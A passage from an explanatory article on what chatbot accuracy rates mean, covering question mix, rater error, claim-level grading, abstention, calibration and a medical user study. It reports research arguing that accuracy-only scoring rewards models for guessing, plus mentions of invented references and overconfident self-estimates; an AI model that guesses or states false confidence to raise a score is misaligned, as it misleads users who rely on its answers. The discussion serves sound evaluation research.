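| ChatGPT and YouChat, January and May 2023 | 100 questions from ten fields | The expert who wrote the question | Top two of five grades | 55.5% |
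| Early ChatGPT, 2023 | 517 Stack Overflow questions | Two researchers, usually one per answer | No error of any kind | 48% |
| Early ChatGPT, October 2023 | 25 shoulder questions that ChatGPT wrote | Three surgeons | Average of at least 5 out of 6, and adequately complete | 100% |
| Five chatbots, February 2025 | 50 health questions meant to strain them | Two experts per field | Unproblematic | 50% |
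| Several assistants, 2025 | News questions in 14 languages | Journalists | No significant issue | 55% |
| Six models, June 2026 | 150 voting questions in English | Seven analysts | Accurate and complete | 71% |

Few of these rows can be compared directly. Early ChatGPT scored 11 points higher on quiz questions than on Google queries with the same rater and scoring rule, so that gap comes from the questions and their answer keys. The 3,020 queries also allow a fairly direct comparison of three models, although a different person graded GPT-4. If the lower of its two published figures is correct, early ChatGPT scored slightly below text-davinci-003.

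Most other pairs of rows differ in questions, raters and scoring rule. The six models of June 2026 are far better than early ChatGPT, but their rate in the last column is slightly lower (71% against 73%). Their questions involved recent changes in election law, and incomplete answers counted against them.

### The mix of questions

An accuracy rate is a weighted average. Suppose an evaluator divides the questions into types. If a_k is the accuracy on type k and w_k is that type's share of the questions, the overall rate is

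R = Σ w_k × a_k

The shares add up to 1. Evaluators set them when they choose the questions, often without intending to.

The Stack Overflow study shows how much the shares can matter. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, the final version of that study, gave popular, average and unpopular questions similar weight, so ChatGPT's rates of 55%, 46% and 42% averaged out at 48%. But the popular questions averaged about 28,750 views, the average ones 905 and the unpopular ones 42. Weighting the groups by these averages gives

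0.968 × 55% + 0.030 × 46% + 0.001 × 42% ≈ 55%

This calculation is only illustrative, because viewing a Stack Overflow page isn't the same as asking ChatGPT a question. Programmers may turn to a chatbot when they can't find a popular page about their problem. The new figure is also less precise than the old one, because it depends almost entirely on the 179 popular questions. Its 95% interval runs from about 48% to 62%.

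However these three groups are weighted, the overall rate must fall between the lowest group's 42% and the highest group's 55%. The weights matter more when the groups' rates are further apart, as in a test on pituitary adenomas, which are usually benign tumours of a gland at the base of the brain.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) put 256 questions to GPT-4 in March 2025 for *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas*. Two senior neurosurgeons graded the answers, and a third settled their disagreements.

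| Source of the questions | Number | Completely correct | Completely correct, or partially correct but usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question banks | 173 | 47.4% | 75.7% |
| Patients and their families | 60 | 71.7% | 95.0% |
| Treatment guidelines | 23 | 78.3% | 100% |
| All | 256 | 55.8% | 82.4% |

The overall 55.8% is close to the question-bank figure because two thirds of the questions came from question banks. If the three sources were weighted equally, the overall rate would be 66%. The 24-point gap between patients' questions and question-bank items is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the gap between patients' questions and guideline questions.

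Chen and colleagues suggest that question-bank items require more analysis, while guideline questions have more generic answers. Twenty of the question-bank items were multiple-choice, so the 47.4% doesn't measure only open questions. The researchers corrected the grammar of real questions from patients and translated them from Chinese into English, and GPT-4 might have done worse on the original wording.

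The researchers also asked every question twice, and the two answers got the same grade for only 68.4% of the questions. The other grades changed because the answers differed, or perhaps because the neurosurgeons were more or less strict at the time. Increases and decreases in grades can partly cancel out in an overall rate.

### What people ask ChatGPT

Realistic weights would require data on what people ask, and OpenAI has the most because it holds the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed a representative sample from before August 2025. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a relatively small share. The 48% from Stack Overflow therefore describes a kind of question most conversations don't contain.

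Information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The same three uses still led in August 2026, when OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put images and other media at 7.8% of messages. These data cover only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says they probably underrepresent business and technical use.

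Outside researchers have to ask users for their conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. The share of conversations that sought information fell only modestly over three years.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the growth in OpenAI's data. The researchers classified conversations by what the user wanted, while OpenAI's 24% is for a topic category. A request for practical guidance can also seek information. The participants were online gig workers, and two thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries. In a smaller comparison, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classified 20% of Australian conversations as information seeking.

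None of these studies provides weights for the formula. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's information category covers everything from medical symptoms to celebrity trivia. An evaluator would need to know how many questions concern obscure subjects, recent changes or false claims, because these affect accuracy. The mix also varies between countries. Health was a distinctive subject in India and Brazil, current affairs in Nigeria, and religion in Nigeria and Pakistan. One chatbot could therefore have different accuracy rates in different countries even if it answered each type of question equally well everywhere.

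Grading answers from real conversations avoids having to choose weights. OpenAI has done this for its own models from 2024 and 2025, with web browsing switched on. The figures below come from its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* and are not an independent evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes gpt-5-main as the fast version of GPT-5 and gpt-5-thinking as the version that reasons before it answers.

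| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

About 79% of GPT-4o's responses and 95% of gpt-5-thinking's were free of major errors. These rates probably reflect ordinary use better than any in the first table, because the questions came from users. But OpenAI also decided what counted as a major error, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the conversations are private.

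### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Raters can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Suppose they accept a share Se of the right answers and reject a share Sp of the wrong ones. (Medical statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity.) If the true accuracy rate is p, the observed rate q is

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term covers right answers that the raters accept, and the second covers wrong answers that get past them. Solving for p gives

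p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The 12 programmers in the Stack Overflow study overlooked misinformation 39% of the time, so their Sp was 0.61. Suppose raters like them accept 95% of right answers and report an accuracy rate of 80%. The true rate is then (0.80 + 0.61 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.61 − 1), or about 73%. Out of 1,000 answers, 732 would be right and 268 wrong, and the raters would accept 695 of the right ones and 105 of the wrong ones, for a total of 800.

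More careful raters would change the conclusion. The two people who marked ChatGPT's answers for Wang and colleagues agreed 95.6% of the time. If the first person's verdicts were correct, that is consistent with Se and Sp both being about 0.95. An observed 80% would then mean a true rate of 83%, because these raters would wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accepted. If Se were 0.95 and Sp were 0.80, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out and the true rate would also be 80%.

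Lenient raters inflate low accuracy rates the most, because there are more wrong answers for them to miss. If every answer were wrong, raters with the programmers' Sp of 0.61 would still mark 39% of them correct. With that Sp and the same Se, an observed accuracy of 60% would mean a true accuracy of 38%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of Se and Sp. The 95% interval for the 39% is at least as wide as 28% to 52%, and across that range the corrected rate in the first example falls from 78% to 65%. The correction also magnifies the sampling error in q, by a factor of 1.8 in this case.

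A second problem is that a rater's Se and Sp depend on the answers being rated. The programmers' Sp would presumably have been higher if they had faced only obvious mistakes. Evaluators could measure both by mixing in answers they already know to be right or wrong, but the known errors would have to be about as hard to spot as the chatbot's own.

### Grading claims instead of answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore graded each claim separately. The researchers asked ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 and Perplexity for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes its own language models.

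Starting from a language model's draft, freelancers divided each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Other freelancers then compared each statement with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score for a biography is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports. A model's FActScore is the average score of its biographies, with declined requests left out.

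Min and colleagues measured the share of claims in AI-written biographies that Wikipedia supported. The share was 42.5% for Text-davinci-003, 58.3% for ChatGPT, which made about 35 claims per biography, and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. A true claim can count against a model if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, they found that three were labelling mistakes, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page.

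Scores depend heavily on how abstentions and irrelevant claims are counted. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies. Counting each abstention as zero lowers its score from 58.3% to 50.0%, while ignoring irrelevant claims instead raises it to about 65%. Text-davinci-003 almost never declined, so counting abstentions as zero halves ChatGPT's lead over it, from 16 points to 8.

ChatGPT scored 80% on the people who appeared most often in training text and 16% on those who appeared least often. Min and colleagues sampled evenly across categories of people, so obscure people probably made up more of their sample than of users' questions. If nine in ten questions were about the most common group and one in ten about the rarest, the expected score would be about 74%.

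Models with similar scores can also write very different amounts. By an automatic estimate, GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT, but it declined less often and made 61 claims per biography instead of 37, so it gave many more correct facts and many more errors. Omissions don't lower the score. In the paper's example, every claim in a biography of Mary I of England could be accurate even if it left out something as crucial as how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

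Raters who fail an answer for any error, as the Stack Overflow raters did, will report much lower accuracy than raters who grade each claim separately. An assistant that gets each claim right 95% of the time would score 95% if raters graded claims, but only 36% if they graded whole answers containing 20 claims each (0.95^20, assuming errors are independent). With 35 claims per answer, it would score 17%.

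Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the difference smaller. Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of biographies, and thought this was partly because early mistakes led to later ones.

OpenAI's figures for real conversations show a similar difference. GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per response, and 12.9% of its claims were wrong. If the errors had been independent, about two thirds of its responses would have contained at least one, but only 20.6% contained a major error. Some of this difference is probably because errors cluster in the same responses, and the rest is because the 20.6% figure leaves out minor errors. OpenAI's table doesn't separate the two effects.

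Counting errors per claim instead of per response also affects which model scores better. OpenAI's o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o but a slightly higher share of responses with a major error. It made more claims per response, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Both differences might be due to chance.

Long answers tend to score lower when a single error counts as failure and higher when graders award points for what an answer includes. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI adjusts scores on HealthBench, its medical test, for length. It deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies.

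Before the length adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. GPT-5.1's replies were longer, averaging 4,222 characters compared with 2,904 for GPT-5, and after the adjustment GPT-5 led by 57.7 to 50.9. The adjustment also reversed the order of two newer models. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment, but GPT-5.6 Sol led by 57.0 to 56.5 after it. Discouraging padding is reasonable, but the developer chose the size of the penalty.

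Raters can disagree even when they grade single claims, which are simpler to judge. In Min and colleagues' study, pairs of freelancers agreed on 90% of the ChatGPT claims they both graded. But in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students labeled 200 claims from the FActScore dataset and agreed on only 73%. The accuracy rates from their labels could differ by anywhere from 0 to 27 points, depending on how often the same student was the more lenient one.

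A small OpenAI model labelled the same 200 claims and agreed with one student 76.5% of the time and with the other 77.0%. The researchers took this as support for using the model as a judge. It does suggest that the model could replace either student about as well as the other student could. But the students disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of the claims, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

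### Several questions from one author

When one person writes several questions and grades all the answers, the results may not be independent, because a strict grader may mark down all of them. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per author and ρ is the correlation between the results for two questions by the same author. If ρ is 0, the answers are independent. If it is 1, an author's first question already reveals the result for all the others. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

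The researchers asked each Vanderbilt physician for six questions but did not publish the correlation between answers to the same physician's questions. If we assume it was 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 180 answers provide about as much information as 90 independent ones. The margin of error around the 57.8% then grows from 7 points to 10. With a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample would be 144 and the margin about 8 points.

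Clustering matters more when a few people grade many answers each. The ten experts who tested ChatGPT and YouChat graded 20 answers each. With the same correlation of 0.2, their 200 answers give about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the margin of error is 15 points instead of 7. Recruiting more experts would be better than asking the same ten for more questions, which would not help much because the effective sample could never exceed 50 (10 / 0.2).

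Claim-by-claim grading has the same problem. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 5,400 claims about only 157 people, and accuracy depended heavily on how well known each person was. A correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same biography would reduce the sample to the equivalent of about 700 independent claims.

### Which choice matters most

For long answers, the scoring rule has probably changed the rate most. The rate for the Vanderbilt answers is 39% or 80% depending on the cut-off, and the rate for the radiation oncology answers ranges from 4% to 100% depending on how one combines the six physicians' grades. But some of these rules are hard to defend. A reasonable person might choose either 5 or 6 as the cut-off for the Vanderbilt answers, and the rates at those two cut-offs differ by only 18 points.

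The pituitary study offers a better comparison because it varied both the questions and the scoring rule while keeping the same model and grading panel. Accepting "partially correct but usable" answers raised the overall rate by 27 points. Under the strict rule, the gap between question-bank items and guideline questions was 31 points. Question choice and scoring rule therefore mattered about equally, although the guideline figure comes from only 23 questions.

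For short questions with an answer key, the choice of questions probably affects the rate more than the scoring rule does, as long as a person checks the answers. When the answer is a single name or date, the rule can change the result less. Early ChatGPT's accuracy on Google queries and quiz questions differed by 11 points under the same rule, and the gap between familiar and obscure subjects can be much wider.

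The choice of rater matters more when the task leaves more to judgment. Individually, the six oncologists would have reported rates from 56% to 100% for the same 25 answers. When raters had an answer key, replacing one with another changed the rate for ChatGPT's answers to Natural Questions by only about one percentage point. All these effects, except that of changing raters who have a key, are larger than the six-point difference between early ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same queries.

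In several studies, the effects of questions and raters can't be separated. At Vanderbilt and in the test with ten experts, the person who wrote each question also graded the answer. A low score could mean a hard question or a strict grader, and adding more questions graded the same way would not show which.

The shoulder surgeons' rate was 100% and Vanderbilt's was 57.8%, although both used the same scales and similar cut-offs. The gap could likewise come from easier questions, more lenient graders or the averaging of three scores. To find out how much each contributed, the surgeons and the Vanderbilt physicians would have to grade the same answers to both sets of questions.

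## What an accuracy rate tells a user about reliability

A user can't safely rely on a chatbot just because it answered 80% of test questions correctly. The user's own questions may not resemble the test's, the chatbot may no longer run the model the evaluators tested, errors may be more common on some kinds of questions than others, and the user may not notice the mistakes.

### From a test score to reliance

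Evaluators tend to choose questions that are difficult, unambiguous or easy to check, so test questions may differ from the ones users ask. When Jackson and colleagues compared models in six fields in November 2025, models from three different companies took the top places, so the best assistant for a legal question may not be the best for a medical one. The model a user gets may also differ from the one tested, since a product can keep its name through updates and a free account may run a weaker model.

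Errors cluster on obscure facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation. "Hallucination" is the usual name for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. A language model first learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns that recur constantly, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so it can't work out a birthday that its training text left out.

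The number of facts that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has had only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no false statements. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear in the text often.

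*PhantomBench* (2026) also describes invented information as mostly about rare concepts. This is a particular problem in medicine and law, where many terms are rare and users often lack the expertise to spot a mistake. Rarity doesn't explain all invented information, though. Authors publicise their work, so most academic references should appear several times in the training text, yet models have often invented references. The subject also seems to matter, since *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a test on well-established scientific topics in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references.

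Because of this clustering, a score of 80% may combine 95% accuracy on familiar questions with 35% on obscure ones.

The number of errors that do harm also depends on how many the user notices. The programmers in the Stack Overflow study overlooked 39% of wrong answers. If 20 out of 100 answers from an assistant are wrong and the user overlooks 39% of those, she accepts about 8 wrong answers. If she also accepts all 80 right answers, about 9% of the roughly 88 answers she accepts are wrong.

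This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real user. The programmers could compare each answer with a human one and look things up, and someone who reads a single reply in a hurry may overlook far more errors. If an assistant is wrong only 10% of the time but its user overlooks 80% of the errors, she still accepts a wrong answer 8% of the time. People can therefore be no better off with a more accurate model if they check its answers less carefully.

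### Declining to answer

Suppose assistant A answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Assistant B answers 74 of them correctly and 6 incorrectly, and declines the other 20. A has the higher accuracy rate, 80% against 74%, but 92.5% of the answers B gives are correct (74 out of 80).

If both have the same information, B has given up 6 right answers to avoid 14 wrong ones. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about 43% (6/14) as much harm as a right one does good. Someone who only wants ideas for a quiz team and will check them later is better off with the other assistant.

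Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The other two rows of the table are calculated from the scores Artificial Analysis publishes for the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, and their last column excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
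|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 92% to 93% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are close to a real example of A and B. Both tests use deliberately hard questions.

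Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of any model, at 4%, but this doesn't mean that 4% of its answers are wrong.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring by accuracy alone helps hallucinations persist, because a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of the ten influential evaluations they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations. Developers choose data and training methods partly by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

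"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. For example, the question could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. For a confidence threshold of t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t / (1 − t). If a model is right with probability q, its average score from answering is q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t), which is positive only if q is greater than t.

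*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, adds an experiment with SimpleQA. Four models answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of all questions, but its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. Errors fell by about two thirds for GPT-5 and Grok 4 and by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5, and all three also lost accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this method, even though it removed most of the errors in three of the four models.

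Users can check an answer by asking the question in two separate chats and discarding the answer if the two disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, about 87% of the answers that passed this check were right, compared with 71% of all its answers. But roughly a third of the discarded answers were also right, and the check can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

When the researchers announced a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each error, all four models scored below zero without the double check, which is worse than a program would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question.

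Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose newer small model looks better than its older one under the scoring they recommend. That doesn't affect the logic of the argument, which anyone can check. It is less certain how much of the problem the scoring explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but doesn't separate them by experiment.

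In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the argument altogether. They hold that language models only continue patterns of words and have no internal way to detect when they lack a fact, so new incentives can change the style of their answers but not the cause of the errors. They propose an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail.

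Their objection goes too far. The model that declined 52% of SimpleQA questions was right nearly twice as often, when it answered, as the model that declined almost none. The two models differ in other ways, but Gemini 3 Pro also became more reliable by comparing its own answers, with no outside source of facts. Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they say that incentives can't supply missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues would agree, since they want the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

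Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argued in an article republished by ScienceAlert that companies have little reason to build cautious assistants, because users want confident answers to every question and working out whether to answer takes extra computation. Raters in Hosking's study marked replies down more for refusals than for factual errors, which supports the claim about users. Still, Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon, which often declines to answer, so the commercial pressure is evidently not overwhelming.

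### Stated confidence

An assistant can answer and state how confident it is instead of declining. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them attach a percentage to each answer. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Being 90% confident costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who picks one of four options at random and states 25% confidence averages 0.1875.

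Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, but this alone doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25. No perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show miscalibration. It was badly overconfident on questions about physical scenes and about the exact wording of books. Opus 4.6 erred the other way and was right more often than its stated confidence implied.

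ffrench-Constant and colleagues also stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin at the top of the table, since the most accurate model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which tied for the best Brier score to three decimal places. The test also used no open factual questions, and newer models have since appeared.

A newer model was far too confident on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its estimates of its chance of success averaged 62%, and it resolved nine (10%). Resolving nine open conjectures is a considerable achievement, but a mathematician relying on those estimates would have expected about 54. Research mathematics is very different from looking up facts,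 so the size of this gap doesn't carry over to everyday questions.

A user who wants to know which answers to check needs discrimination, meaning that the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Good calibration wouldn't guarantee this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

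Yona and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right one had higher confidence 71% of the time, which is within the range other researchers have measured on factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At 85%, the top of that range, it would still have had to withhold about 28%.

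This is a serious obstacle to reducing errors through abstention without losing many right answers. The simulation may overstate the problem for the newest models, since Gemini 4 Carbon made few errors on hard questions and still got most of them right, but the model's scores don't show how many right answers it withheld.

Yona and colleagues would rather have models explicitly hedge doubtful answers than withhold them, so that users still get the correct ones. A hedge would mean that the model might well answer differently if asked again, so it wouldn't help users spot errors that the model repeats with confidence.

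### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Even an accurate assistant may not help its users much. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) compared chatbots working alone with people using them. Most of the researchers were at the University of Oxford, and three of the 11 had positions at AI companies, none of which made the tested models.

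Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

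| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best course of action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

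The table shows that part of the loss happened during the conversation. The researchers read 30 transcripts and found that 16 participants left out important information in their first message, and only seven of those added more later. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described a dangerous brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

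The share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell further when participants wrote down their conclusions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Their shorter lists also gave them fewer opportunities to name a relevant condition, which explains some of the drop.

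The models' test scores did not predict how well participants did. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of participants got the scenario for that condition right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

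These numbers may not apply directly to today's assistants. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions before it answers. The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone who is actually ill may describe the symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. The models working alone received the whole scenario in writing, which no patient provides. This makes the comparison less fair to the participants, but most medical evaluations, including the one at Vanderbilt, also give models the whole case in writing.

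On a web page about the study, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. Their data support this for naming conditions but not for deciding what to do, where the groups did not differ significantly.

### Compared with what?

An error rate of 20% doesn't show whether a chatbot is worth using unless it can be compared with the error rate of the alternative, because whatever a user turns to instead will also be wrong some of the time. Most of the evaluations of early ChatGPT don't include that comparison. The Stack Overflow researchers, for instance, didn't count the errors in the human answers.

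A few comparisons exist, such as Bean's control group. Xu's Google users did worse than ChatGPT users on a simple look-up but better at fact-checking. In ConfidenceBench, a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, against 82.7% for the best model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, Artificial Analysis gives human scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts, even with web access. A chatbot that got half of those questions right would be less reliable than the experts but much more reliable than the skilled non-experts. The last two tests are multiple-choice, and there is still little evidence on how the assistants of late 2026 compare with people who look up ordinary facts themselves.

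The right comparison also depends on what the user would otherwise have done. For someone who can phone a doctor, it is the doctor. A user who would have left the question alone has no other source to compare the chatbot with, and a wrong answer may be worse than none.

A comparison between groups can make a poor result look acceptable. In Bean's study, only 43% of all responses were correct, so most people in every group chose the wrong level of care. The chatbot users did about as well as the control group, which suggests that the chatbots did no harm to people's choices.

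Users need the absolute accuracy rate to decide whether to check an answer. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm from acting on it, outweighs the effort of the check. If a mistake would waste an hour and a reliable check takes two minutes, checking is worthwhile whenever more than one answer in 30 is wrong, even if Google is wrong more often. A drug dose would be worth checking even if only one answer in a thousand were wrong, because a mistake could do far more harm than wasting an hour.
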